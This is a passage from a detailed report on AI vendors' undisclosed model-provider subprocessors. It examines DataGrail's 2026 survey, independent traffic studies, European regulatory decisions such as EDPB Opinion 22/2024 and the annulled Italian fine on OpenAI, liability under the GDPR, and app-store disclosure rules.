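A list of names still leaves out what each company receives. Fluid Attacks, which tests software for security flaws, has a separate page about its use of OpenAI, *Subprocessor OpenAI* (2026). It states that Fluid Attacks may send OpenAI text, information about vulnerabilities, or source code. According to the page, OpenAI doesn't train on the data and normally deletes its safety logs within 30 days, but may keep them longer if the law requires it. Because of that exception, the statement would have stayed true during the 2025 court order against OpenAI. The page doesn't mention whether people at OpenAI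 can read the logs or which of Fluid Attacks' features use OpenAI.

Most customers have many vendors, and each vendor has its own suppliers. *Trust, Because You Can't Verify* (2024), an interview study of how universities buy software, quotes a participant who compared this to "a spider web". Some universities required vendors to disclose their suppliers at the start of a contract, but all of them struggled to keep up with the audits. The IARDC, which regulates lawyers in Illinois, advises them to find out which model a product uses before licensing it.

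### What DataGrail did

DataGrail published its findings on May 27, 2026. *Data Privacy Trends 2026* (DataGrail, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 2,400 leading business systems and found that 63.6% of AI vendors "don't disclose their subprocessors in legal documentation". In the subheading of the press release, *Privacy and AI Trends Report 2026*, Lovett (2026) writes more cautiously that the vendors "may not be disclosing" them.

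DataGrail's chief executive, Daniel Barber, described the method in VentureBeat's *DataGrail report finds your vendor may be sending data to AI models* (2026). DataGrail noted the AI companies named in each vendor's data processing agreement, then looked for signs of others in the vendor's product documentation, marketing, API connections and code on GitHub. For example, if the documentation described features that used three AI companies but the agreement mentioned only OpenAI, DataGrail treated this as a gap.

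VentureBeat asked Barber whether some of these vendors might be using their own technology. He was "very confident" that the gaps were real, partly because DataGrail's software connects to these systems. He gave the example of a recruiting tool whose agreement lists Claude but which also uses OpenAI and Gemini to process thousands of résumés. He named no such vendor, so the example is best read as hypothetical.

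DataGrail's other main figure is that 32.8% of AI systems involve at least one high-risk activity, such as processing sensitive data or enabling automated decisions. This figure counts only activities that vendors disclosed. Among the systems with such disclosures, 47.1% process personal data, 20.7% could power automated decisions, 16.5% process sensitive data such as health information, and 7.5% process biometric data. The most common of these activities, processing personal data, applies to almost any business software. DataGrail argues that the true share is higher because vendors underreport, which is plausible.

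### What else could explain a missing name

How many vendors the 63.6% represents is unclear. Help Net Security's *145 AI laws passed in 2025* describes all 2,400 as providers that advertised AI, so about 1,526 would have a gap. But DataGrail's own wording could also mean that only some of the 2,400 were AI vendors. If 1,000 were, for example, 636 would have a gap.

The accounts also differ on which documents DataGrail read. LaCasse writes in *How shadow AI and hidden subprocessors are challenging governance and compliance efforts* that DataGrail reviewed "data protection assessments". *What Privacy Leaders Are Saying About AI* (Phippen, 2026), an article on DataGrail's website, refers to data processing agreements, as Barber did. LaCasse probably misread the abbreviation "DPA". Companies usually keep data protection assessments to themselves, so DataGrail would have had trouble collecting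 2,400 of them.

If DataGrail relied mainly on the agreements, it could have missed names that vendors published elsewhere. OpenAI's agreement, for example, doesn't name any outside subprocessors but gives the address of a web page that does. DataGrail may count such pages as "legal documentation", but it doesn't say so in its public summaries.

A vendor can also advertise another company's model without sending that company any data. Microsoft did this when it ran OpenAI's models for Copilot on its own cloud, so comparing its marketing with its subprocessor list would have wrongly suggested that the list was incomplete. The table shows how several arrangements might look to someone using DataGrail's method.

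| What the vendor does | What a comparison of documents might find | Is an AI subprocessor missing from the vendor's disclosures? |
|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts to OpenAI and names it nowhere | AI features, but no AI company in the agreement | Yes |
| Names OpenAI but also sends prompts to Google | One AI company in the agreement, two in the product documentation | Yes |
| Names OpenAI only on a separate web page | No AI company in the agreement | No |
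| Runs an open-weight model on its own servers | AI features, but no AI company in the agreement | No |
| Lets customers connect their own OpenAI accounts | OpenAI in the product documentation but not in the agreement | Probably not, because the customer has its own contract with OpenAI |

Code on GitHub is also ambiguous, because a vendor's engineers might have written a connection to Anthropic for an experiment or for an internal tool that never handles customers' data. None of DataGrail's sources, as Barber described them, would show a particular customer's text reaching an AI company.

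The 63.6% figure could also be too low. VentureBeat describes it as the share of vendors that do not disclose "a third-party AI subprocessor", which seems to mean vendors that name none at all. Barber told LaCasse that a vendor may disclose one AI company while using two, three or four. If DataGrail left those vendors out of the 63.6%, the share with incomplete lists would be higher. DataGrail would also miss a vendor that did not name its supplier in its agreement, marketing or public code.

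DataGrail benefits from the finding. Barber called scepticism on this point "a fair statement", but said his company doesn't sell a service for keeping these agreements up to date. That is only a partial answer, because Phippen's article cites the finding as a reason to use detection tools and also advertises DataGrail's system detection, which he says finds 50% more apps than a manual search.

There are still good reasons to think the problem is real. Anna Westfelt, a privacy lawyer who spoke at DataGrail's webinar, said that in her experience subprocessor lists are "often inaccurate and out of date". Barber attributes this to engineers now releasing features faster than lawyers can update the documents. He also thought it "quite likely" that some vendors don't know all the companies their suppliers use. This would produce many incomplete lists without anyone trying to hide anything.

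The survey is good evidence that a customer can't rely on the data processing agreement alone to learn which AI companies a product uses, but much weaker evidence of how many vendors send data to AI companies they haven't disclosed anywhere. Barber overstated the finding when he told LaCasse that 63.6% of the agreements "are not actually accurate", because an accurate agreement can leave the names to a web page. But if even half of the flagged vendors had no such explanation, nearly a third of AI vendors would be failing to disclose a company that processes their customers' data.

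### What independent researchers have measured

Academic studies cover far fewer products than DataGrail, but some recorded actual traffic. In *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), Vekaria, Canino and colleagues tested ten popular Chrome extensions that add an AI assistant to the browser, each with between 30,000 and 4 million installs. The researchers used each one on 20 websites, half of them private pages such as a university health portal. They asked it to summarise the page and answer a question about it, and decrypted everything that left the browser.

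Nine of the ten extensions sent the request to the vendor's own server. The tenth, ChatGPT for Google, contacted OpenAI's website directly because its users link their own ChatGPT accounts. Several extensions sent the full page. One of them, Merlin, also collected what people typed into forms, including a Social Security number on a US tax authority page, and passed users' questions to Google Analytics. The study's overview of what each extension disclosed lists identifying information and location for Merlin, but not website content. The extensions may have changed since the study.

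Chatbot websites have a similar problem with trackers, the scripts that companies add to their pages for analytics and advertising. A tracker can report a page's title, and chatbots often make the title out of the user's question, for example "Leaving an abusive husband". *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that trackers with default settings picked up both prompts and titles on AI chat platforms. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), which measured 20 popular chatbots, found widespread tracking that could expose what people wrote and who they were, though private modes reduced it substantially. The recipients were analytics and advertising companies, so the studies don't measure how often vendors conceal a model provider.

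The closest independent comparison with DataGrail's survey is the count by Georgiou and colleagues, in which nine of the 14 apps that disclosed outside AI processing did not name the provider. That share, 64%, is almost the same as DataGrail's figure, but the match is a coincidence. The nine apps did tell users that an outside AI company was involved, and the sample is tiny. The count is reliable, because two researchers labelled the policies by hand and two language models independently identified the same five apps that named a provider. Three further apps, Talkie, Ash and Neurofit, have an AI chatbot as their main feature but don't mention outside AI processing. They may run their own models or may have left out a provider.

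Vague policies make such gaps hard to count. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) compared Android apps' privacy policies with the data labels in Google's app store. Among 100 apps that a researcher checked by hand, many policies described sharing only in phrases like "we may share your information". When a policy didn't specify what the app shared, the researchers assumed the app shared every type of data it collected. A different assumption would have produced a different number of mismatches. DataGrail must have made similar decisions about 2,400 vendors, but its public summaries don't explain them.

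### Why traffic analysis stops at the vendor's server

Researchers read an app's encrypted traffic by installing their own security certificate on a phone or laptop and routing its connections through a computer they control. That computer decrypts each message, records it and passes it on. Many apps resist this by accepting only the vendor's certificate. Georgiou and colleagues could decrypt the traffic of eight of the 20 apps they tested, and for the other 12 they saw only which servers the apps contacted.

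Decrypting everything would not have solved the main problem, which is that the vendor's server calls the model provider over a separate connection that doesn't pass through the phone or the researchers' computer. The researchers see only the vendor's answer, which looks much the same whether the vendor ran the model itself or called OpenAI, Google or both.

Traffic from the user's phone or browser sometimes hints at the model provider. Vekaria and colleagues found the name of the chosen model, such as gpt-4o-mini, in the extensions' requests to their own servers. This strongly suggests an OpenAI model but doesn't show which company ran it, since Microsoft also offers OpenAI's models on Azure.

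Researchers can also try to recognise a model by its behaviour. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) describes a tool called LLMmap, which sends an app test questions and analyses the answers, and a method that uses the timing of the words as they arrive. These methods can suggest which model wrote an answer, but not which company's computers it ran on, how much of the user's data the prompt contained, or whether anyone kept a copy.

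The vendor's arrangement with its provider also can't be seen in the phone's traffic. *Position* describes an OpenAI programme that offered developers free daily usage if they shared their API inputs and outputs with the company. An app would send the same traffic from the phone whether or not its developer had accepted this offer.

Users can't easily check from the model provider's side either. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that some providers exclude other companies' apps from their privacy policies. Anthropic's policy, for example, doesn't cover apps that run on Claude in the background when Anthropic is only a processor. The user has to go back to the app's policy, which may list the provider only as "AI services".

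Asking the vendor can work better. On November 15, 2026, Georgiou and colleagues sent their findings to the developers of all 25 apps, and three had replied by November 19. One was Hapday, a wellness app whose policy had mentioned AI without naming a provider. Hapday acknowledged that it should have named the outside services the researchers had reported. It said it had updated its policy on November 18 to explain what data each service may receive and to name its AI providers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

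## What European regulators have required and punished

Hapday named its AI providers three days after researchers contacted it, but it could have ignored the researchers. A European data protection authority can demand the same information, order a company to change its contracts and impose a fine. Since 2024, these regulators have held that a customer should know every company in its vendor's processing chain. But their enforcement cases have mostly concerned other duties. One ended with a rewritten Microsoft contract, and in another a court annulled the €15 million fine that Italy's regulator had imposed on OpenAI.

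### What a customer must know about its vendor's suppliers

Opinion 22/2024, which the EDPB adopted on October 7, 2024, sets the standard. Denmark's regulator had asked whether a controller, usually the vendor's customer, must identify only the companies its vendor hires or also the companies those companies hire. The EDPB answered that the controller must identify all of them. The controller should have each company's name, address and contact person at hand, along with a description of what that company does with the data.

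The GDPR doesn't state this duty explicitly, so the EDPB derives it from others. A controller has to react quickly when a company in the chain suffers a breach, and pass on corrections and deletions to everyone who received the data. It also has to answer people who ask where their data went. In *Österreichische Post*, a 2023 case about Austria's postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that the controller must tell them the recipients' actual identities, unless it is impossible to identify the recipients or the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. A shop's privacy notice can mention "IT service providers", but if a shopper asks who received her complaint, the shop normally has to name its help-desk vendor and OpenAI.

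The customer must also verify that each company offers sufficient protection. This duty applies whatever the risk, but the amount of checking can vary. A garden centre that uses AI to draft its newsletter would probably only need to read its vendor's documents. A clinic that uses AI to summarise patient records should check what its vendor tells it about each company, for example through questionnaires, independent audit reports or a visit, and repeat the checks from time to time.

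Customers don't have to collect every contract between their vendor and its subprocessors. They can rely on the vendor's information unless it seems incomplete or inaccurate, or raises questions. A customer who notices that a product uses more AI companies than its agreement names, as the recruiting tool in DataGrail's example does, should ask about it. The EDPB also expects customers to check a sample of the contracts, though it warns that a contract doesn't prove a company does what it promised.

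The law firm HSF Kramer, in *EDPB Opinion How far down the supply chain do controller duties extend*, wrote that the opinion appears to impose significant additional burdens on controllers. If a company used 30 products, each vendor had 15 subprocessors and each of those had ten more, the company would have 4,980 entries to track, although many would be duplicates. But the EDPB expects the vendor to supply the names, and a vendor can compile its chain once and send the same list to every customer. Verification is harder, because a small customer such as a bakery has no realistic way to inspect OpenAI.

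The opinion also covers government orders, which matters because a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve data in 2025. Some contracts let the processor depart from the customer's instructions when a law or a binding government order requires it. The EDPB concluded that such an exception is not illegal in itself, but that it doesn't release the processor from its GDPR obligations or count as an instruction from the customer. If a foreign court orders a vendor to keep a Dutch firm's prompts, the vendor can't argue that the firm asked for this by signing the contract.

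### Telling people about recipients when the names are masked

Some vendors replace names with placeholders before they send a prompt to a model provider. Their customers generally still have to tell people about the provider, under the Court of Justice's September 4, 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB*.

The case began when the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It sent some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so Deloitte could not link them to people without extra information. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them it would share their comments with Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, agreed with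 them, but a lower EU court annulled its decision, saying the EDPS should have examined whether the comments were personal data from Deloitte's point of view.

The Court of Justice disagreed in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). It held that the duty to inform people is part of the controller's relationship with them and arises when the controller collects the data. The SRB could identify the authors at that point, so it had to tell them about the transfer whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. The court also held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it. It sent the case back to the lower court, so the dispute was not over.

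The ruling interprets the data protection law for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR uses identical definitions. If a shop's help desk changes "Dennis Maxfield" to "Person 1" before sending his complaint to OpenAI, the shop should still tell its customers that an outside provider receives their messages.

The judgment also helped companies by confirming that pseudonymised data is not personal data for everyone in all cases. A provider with no realistic way to identify Person 1 might therefore fall outside the GDPR for that text. It is hard to be sure of this with free text, because a complaint can describe its author well enough for a stranger to identify her. The argument is also weaker for a vendor like Atlassian than for an outside provider, because Atlassian hosts the originals of the customer pages it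 de-identifies.

### The European Commission's Microsoft 365 contract

The EDPS also began investigating the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 in May 2021, after the Court of Justice had struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States (The Paypers, *EDPS mandates corrections for EU Commission's data protection violations*). On March 8, 2024, the EDPS found that the Commission had infringed several provisions of Regulation 2018/1725, the EU institutions' equivalent of the GDPR.

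Two of the findings would apply to many companies that buy software. According to the EDPS's *European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law*, the Commission did not specify clearly enough in its contract which types of personal data Microsoft could collect and for what purposes. It also failed to provide appropriate safeguards for data that left the European Economic Area. The EDPS held the Commission responsible, as controller, for processing that others carried out on its behalf.

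The EDPS imposed corrective measures instead of a fine, giving the Commission until December 2024 to stop the unlawful data flows and renegotiate its contracts. Digital Watch's *EU reviews Microsoft 365 data compliance* reports that the Commission and Microsoft both challenged the decision in court. The two kept negotiating, and on July 3, 2025 the Commission sent the EDPS further amendments to its data protection terms with Microsoft. Eight days later the supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, closed the case in a letter, *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365* (Wiewiórowski, 2025).

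The new terms also cover government access. For data processed within the European Economic Area, only EU or national law can require Microsoft or its subprocessors to disclose the Commission's data, or to keep a disclosure request secret from it. The EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance with data protection* explains that, outside the area, a foreign law can do so only if it offers essentially equivalent protection. These terms would help any customer worried about an order like the one against OpenAI. But the Commission is a huge customer backed by a regulator's order, and a small engineering firm could hardly get Microsoft to rewrite its contract.

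The 2025 closure also does not amount to approval for using Claude in Copilot, because it concerned a different arrangement. The EDPS (2025) found compliance for Microsoft 365 "as examined", and the examination ended two months before Microsoft first offered Claude in Copilot. The lawyer Stefan Hessel considered the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to keep processing in Europe, the decisive factor (Hessel, in *Proceedings closed*). Microsoft later left Claude outside that boundary.

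### The €15 million fine on OpenAI

On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, after press reports about the breach, Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante suspended the ban on April 11 in exchange for several measures, including a public information campaign.

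The Garante opened formal proceedings on January 26, 2024, and on November 2 it ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million and run a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. The table lists the Garante's charges as they appear in the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026).

| GDPR articles | What the Garante alleged |
|---|---|
| 33 | OpenAI did not notify it of the March 2023 breach |
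| 5(2) and 6 | OpenAI did not show that it had identified a legal basis for training its models before it started |
| 5(1)(a), 12 and 13 | ChatGPT's privacy policy was not transparent enough |
| 24 and 25(1) | OpenAI had no system to check users' ages |
| 83(5)(e) | OpenAI did not run the campaign ordered in April 2023 |

The case matters for AI features because it concerned what a model provider must tell people and whether it may train on their data. None of the charges was about OpenAI's subprocessors or other companies' products that use its models.

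OpenAI asked the court to annul the fine. In March 2025, the court suspended payment on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On March 18, 2026, the court annulled the whole decision because the Garante had no authority to issue it.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates across the EU normally deals with one lead regulator, in the country of its main establishment. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and Ireland's regulator recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on February 15, 2024. The Garante had lawfully opened its proceedings 20 days earlier, but the court held that after that recognition it should have sent the file to Ireland instead of issuing its own fine almost nine months later.

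The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that OpenAI had completed before February 2024. It had sent Ireland only the material on continuing infringements. The court rejected this distinction, relying mainly on a 2019 EDPB opinion. The court reasoned that the distinction would require a regulator to judge the substance of a case before knowing whether it was competent to hear it, and that several regulators could end up with parts of the same case. Other national authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

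The judge described EDPB opinions as "soft law" that gives courts and regulators authoritative guidance but is not a primary source of EU law. Opinion 22/2024 presumably has the same status, so a vendor that ignores it would take a considerable risk.

The court's rule is clear and easy to apply, but it lets a company change regulators during an investigation by opening an office in another country. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), describes the choice of country as a "strategic lever for risk management". The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stress, in a critique summarised in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the law.

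OpenAI therefore can't cite the judgment as evidence that it complied. Three years after the breach, the only decision on the substance had no legal force. A commentary from the Cross-Border Data Forum (2026) questions the size of the fine, which was close to the €20 million penalty against the facial recognition company Clearview AI. But it calls the underlying findings "difficult to contest on the merits". ADVANT Nctm presumes that the Irish regulator will take up those findings. Its June 2026 article mentions no appeal by the Garante and describes the Italian part of the case as closed "for now".

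### Why a missing subprocessor rarely leads to a fine

None of these decisions punished a vendor, or a vendor's customer, for failing to disclose an AI subprocessor. The Italian case closest to an AI feature in workplace software was not about that failure either. Myndoor, a company near Milan, made an add-on for Slack and Microsoft Teams that estimated employees' stress from their messages. Its privacy notice, which the Garante (2026) quotes, told users that an AI model would analyse the text of messages they sent in Slack.

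The Garante closed its investigation into Myndoor on May 14, 2026 without establishing a violation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian Data Protection Authority closed investigation into Myndoor but issued warning*. It issued a formal warning, which regulators can use when planned processing is likely to break the law. PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress-detection plug-in may violate two EU laws* (2026) reports that the warning carried no fine and concerned the aggregated reports of stress levels that the software would produce from messages.

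Cases about unnamed model providers are likely to be rare, because regulators often start from something visible. The Garante says press reports prompted its action against OpenAI and its investigation of the companion app Replika. When a vendor quietly adds a second model provider, journalists and users have nothing to report or complain about, and researchers can't see the call from the vendor's server to the provider. A regulator can demand the vendor's records, but it first needs a reason to suspect that vendor out of thousands.

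A vendor can also fix a missing provider name within a day by adding a line to a web page, and many regulators would probably accept that. If the undisclosed provider caused real harm, the regulator would be more likely to build its case on the harm. The Law Society Gazette's *'Unprecedented' caseload for data watchdog* (2026) reports that the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million in 2025 over transfers of user data to China. A vendor that secretly sent tickets to a provider abroad could similarly face a charge over the transfers, with the missing name as one fact among many.

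### How Ireland supervises AI companies

The one-stop shop gives Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) a large share of the important cases because so many technology companies have their European headquarters there. On September 25, 2026, the DPC (2026) announced a report on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. In that period, it dealt with Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Apple, Meta, LinkedIn, DeepSeek and other companies over about 180 AI products and services.

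Most of this work is voluntary. Companies discuss a product with the Data Protection Commission (DPC) before launch, and the DPC suggests changes. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) calls this arrangement a "quasi-regulatory sandbox", separate from the regulator's formal inquiries. Most of these discussions about AI ended in recommendations.

The DPC's AI workload has grown quickly. In May 2026, a deputy commissioner said that AI accounted for 25% of the DPC's dealings with controllers, and generative AI for 79% of that (Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*). Generative AI therefore accounted for about a fifth of all its dealings with controllers.

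Transparency came up in 72% of the recommendations. *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026) gives the same figure but calls the recommendations decisions. Some companies had withheld information on purpose, for example because criminals might evade a fraud detector if they knew how it worked. The DPC told companies that they can't make up for a missing notice by explaining the processing afterwards. It also warned them against notices that are hard to find, aren't addressed to users, or cover features that people don't use.

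By this standard, OpenAI's help-page disclosure of human reviewers looks weak, as does a vendor's notice that only administrators would read. But the DPC's announcement doesn't connect its recommendations to particular companies, so readers can't tell whether the DPC raised either practice with anyone.

### The December 2026 commitments on private messages

An AI agent connected to someone's email or direct messages can read whatever it finds there. On December 4, 2026, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that several companies had planned to train their models on data extracted from private messages in this way, but had committed not to after talks with the DPC "in recent weeks" (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools*, 2026).

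The DPC stated that training on private communications seriously intrudes on users and non-users and "is not compliant with the GDPR". It promised to hold the companies to their commitments and to take further action if necessary. Several companies also agreed not to train on special category data, such as health information. Talks on that and other issues were continuing.

The commitments cover training only. Suppose Ana connects an agent to her email, and her sister Inês writes to her about a miscarriage. The agent can still read the message and send it to a model, and the model provider may keep it for 30 days. If the company made the commitment, it won't train on the message. But Inês doesn't know that Ana uses an agent, and neither of them can find out from the DPC whether this company is included, because the companies are unnamed, according to Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog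 secures big tech pledge to not train AI*.

The DPC also didn't publish the text of the commitments, so their limits are unclear. "Private communications" evidently includes email and direct messages, but a message to a shop's help desk or a comment in a company's Slack channel is harder to classify. A company might also argue that it can use de-identified text, or numbers derived from messages, such as those Slack uses for its ranking models. The DPC didn't mention an end date or say whether a company could change its mind after giving notice.

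### Negotiated commitments compared with formal decisions

The DPC can also go to court. In August 2024 it asked Ireland's High Court to stop X from training its Grok model on users' public posts. X promised the court that it would suspend the processing of certain data, and later agreed to keep that promise permanently, according to William Fry's *Firm but Fair*. Although a promise to a court is negotiated, the public knows who made it and the court can punish a breach.

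The table compares the main kinds of outcome.

| Outcome | Example | What the public can see | If the company doesn't comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Most of the DPC's discussions about AI products | Totals and common themes | The DPC can open a formal case |
| Commitment to a regulator | No training on private messages, December 2026 | The subject, but no names or text | The DPC promises action "where necessary" |
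| Undertaking to a court | X and Grok, 2024 | The company and the subject | The court can punish it |
| Order | The Commission's use of Microsoft 365 | The infringements and the required changes | The regulator can take further measures |
| Fine | OpenAI in Italy | The charges and the amount | The state can collect the money, unless a court annuls the fine |

The DPC negotiates with companies much more often than it issues final decisions. In 2025 it handled 1,222 supervision engagements across all sectors, 498 of them with multinational technology companies, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*. The DPC's own annual report summarises only 15 final decisions. William Fry's *A Record-Breaking Year* reports that the DPC issued a reprimand in every case where it found an infringement, except TikTok's. Some of the reprimands were for mishandled access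 requests, so the DPC does enforce the right that lets a shopper learn OpenAI's name.

The December commitments have a strong advantage over a fine because, if the companies keep them, nobody's private messages will end up in those models. A fine three years later would not remove the messages from a trained model, and the OpenAI case shows that a court might overturn it. Companies may also be more willing to show a regulator an unfinished product if they don't expect the press to report on it.

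But a secret commitment leaves the public dependent on the regulator. A former employee who saw a company training on emails would not know whether it had broken a promise. A customer choosing between two AI agents can't pick the one whose maker made the commitment. The DPC also explained only briefly why such training breaks the GDPR, so other companies have little reasoning to apply to their own products, and no court has tested that reasoning. Withholding the company's name and the text of its promise seems reasonable while the company is still planning a feature, but the case for it is fairly weak once people can connect their email to the feature.

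### Who is liable when a name is missing

Suppose a shop uses help-desk software whose vendor lists OpenAI as a model provider but also sends tickets to a second provider that it never disclosed. If the second provider leaks a shopper's complaint, the shop, the vendor and the second provider could each be liable, for different reasons.

The vendor has the weakest legal position. It hired a subprocessor without the shop's authorisation, which breaks Article 28 of the GDPR and probably the contract. It is fully liable to the shop for the provider's failures. If it sent the tickets for its own purposes, such as testing a new product, it is also a controller for that processing.

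The shop can't simply blame the vendor, because under Opinion 22/2024 the controller makes the final decision to accept a subprocessor and is responsible for checking it. The Microsoft 365 case shows that a regulator may well act against the customer. In *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras*, a 2023 case about a Lithuanian Covid app, the Court of Justice held that a regulator can fine a controller for what its processor did on its behalf, unless the processor acted for its own purposes or in a way that nobody could reasonably think the controller had accepted. The infringement must also be intentional or negligent. A shop has a good defence if it asked for a full list of subprocessors and the vendor gave it a false one, but a poor defence if it never looked at the list.

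The second provider is not responsible for the vendor's list and might not know that the shop exists. It is liable if its own security was inadequate, and it becomes a controller if it trains on the tickets without instructions. It must also get authorisation for any companies it hires.

The shopper can claim compensation under Article 82 if she suffered damage, which can include distress. If the shop and the vendor are both responsible for the damage, she can recover all of it from either one without working out who was most at fault. If a court awards her €500 and the shop pays, the shop can claim back the vendor's share, perhaps €400 if the vendor was mostly to blame. A liability cap in their contract may reduce what the shop gets from the vendor, but it doesn't limit the shopper's claim. In practice, the hard part is proving her claim, because she first has to discover that the provider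 had her complaint.

The shop faces a higher maximum fine for its incomplete notice than the vendor does for hiring a subprocessor without authorisation, which is slightly odd because the shop may have known nothing about the provider. A breach of Article 28, such as the unauthorised hiring, can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Both limits double for failing to tell people who receives their data. In practice, regulators set fines according to fault and size, so the shop would be unlikely to pay anything near the maximum.

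### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the proposals as legislative simplification that should not come at the expense of fundamental rights. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on a text before the law changes, and in June 2026 ADVANT Nctm still treated the outcome as open.

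The Commission's original text would keep the rules on authorising subprocessors but change the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for a company that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if another company could identify them. This change builds on *EDPS v SRB*. A model provider that receives only masked prompts could then argue more easily that the GDPR doesn't apply to it. The shop that sent the prompts would still have its own duties, since it knows who wrote the complaint.

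The text would also confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI, provided they respect people's interests and give them an unconditional right to object. A vendor that trains on customers' pages would then have a stronger case for relying on that basis. But it would need a way to honour objections from people like Atlassian's hypothetical pharmacist, who has no account with the vendor and no setting to change. Another provision would allow some health and other sensitive data to remain in training sets if the company had tried to keep it out and removed what it found.

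Another proposal would excuse some small businesses from giving a privacy notice when their customers can be expected to know the basic facts already. The exemption is meant for simple relationships, such as that between a craftsman and a client, and would not apply if the business passed the data to other recipients. A plumber who qualified would need to give a notice again if his invoicing software started sending clients' messages to an outside model provider.

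## Rules and records that would let outsiders check the data flows

A privacy notice can name an outside model provider and still be wrong, and readers usually can't tell. Hapday's users can learn much more from its new policy than from the old one, but they still can't check whether the company's list of AI providers is complete.

A data flow is auditable if someone other than the vendor can establish what data went to whom, under which terms and for how long, and can detect a false answer. That person could be a customer, auditor, regulator or researcher, so the flow doesn't have to be public. The check doesn't have to be certain either. Tax authorities inspect few returns, but the risk of getting caught still deters many people from lying. An auditable flow can still be unacceptable. For example, a vendor could prove that it sends all its support tickets to a company that trains models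 on them.

Vendors and regulators could make data flows easier to audit by asking users for permission, keeping registers of suppliers, hiring independent auditors or producing technical evidence.

### Permission at the moment of sharing

In November 2025, Apple revised its *App Review Guidelines* for the App Store to mention AI. Developers must now disclose where they will share personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and get explicit permission first. Apple can remove an app that shares data without consent and expel its developer. 9to5Mac lists the change as a clarification, which seems right because the guideline already required permission to share personal data.

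Apple's reviewers apply the rule. *My App Review Rejection*, a post on Apple's developer forum, quotes a rejection message in which Apple wrote that an app must disclose what data it will send and who will receive it, and get the user's permission before sending anything. The privacy policy must also cover the sharing, but Apple does not accept a policy or terms of service as the only disclosure. A vague phrase like "AI services", common in the policies of mental health apps, would therefore not be enough.

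The same message shows how little Apple can see. It says that the app "appears" to share data with an AI service. If it doesn't, the developer only has to confirm this in a reply and add it to the review information. An app reviewer can see the screens and perhaps the traffic leaving the device, but not the vendor's server calling a model provider, so a developer who falsely claimed to run their own model might well pass review.

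An outsider can install an app to check whether it asks for permission, but can't check whether the company named on the screen is the only one that receives the data.

The rule can hurt honest developers. In *iOS App Review*, the developer of the Tenkobo app describes repeated rejections over its use of Google's Gemini. The developer had listed the data involved and added separate consent controls, then sent Apple pictures and a video of them. Apple may have spotted a real fault, but it kept giving the same reason, which didn't help the developer find it. The developer feared that the company could go bankrupt. The process rewards dishonesty if developers can avoid weeks of argument and get approved by denying that they use an outside model.

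A more basic objection is that the user who gives permission may not be the person whose data is shared. Apple's guideline covers "someone's personal data", which on a literal reading includes the data of a person whose email the user wants summarised. But the rejection message requires only the user's permission, and the app has no practical way to ask the sender. An employee who taps "Allow" on a work phone may have little choice. Apple's review also doesn't cover the same software when people use it in a web browser.

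Google's rule for Android apps is less new than some reports suggested. In its notice to developers, Google Play listed the AI wording under clarifications and wrote that its enforcement standards and practices "remain the same". Google's timeline of policy changes has no separate deadline for the wording. *Apple App Store AI Data Sharing Guidelines*, an article by the software-testing firm QAwerk, instead describes Google as adding "a matching obligation" in July 2026.

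Google Play's *User Data* policy applies its existing rules on third-party code to third-party AI, and the developer remains responsible for compliance. The rules cover data that an app's server passes on, which is how most AI features send data to model providers. However, Google requires an in-app disclosure, followed by consent, only where the sharing "may not be within the reasonable expectation of the user". Apple's rule has no such exception, but under Google's, a developer could argue that anyone who taps "summarise with AI" expects the text to go to an AI company.

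QAwerk also claims that developers must now name every AI vendor in the Data safety section, a summary of data practices on the app's store page. Google's policy requires developers to describe their data sharing there, but to disclose the "parties" in their privacy policy. Developers write both themselves. If an app includes outside code designed to collect sensitive data by default, Google can demand evidence of proper disclosure and consent within two weeks, a power that resembles an audit.

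### Registers of technology suppliers

Since January 17, 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services. The act is mainly meant to keep the financial system running when a supplier fails, but the same kind of register could help people trace their data.

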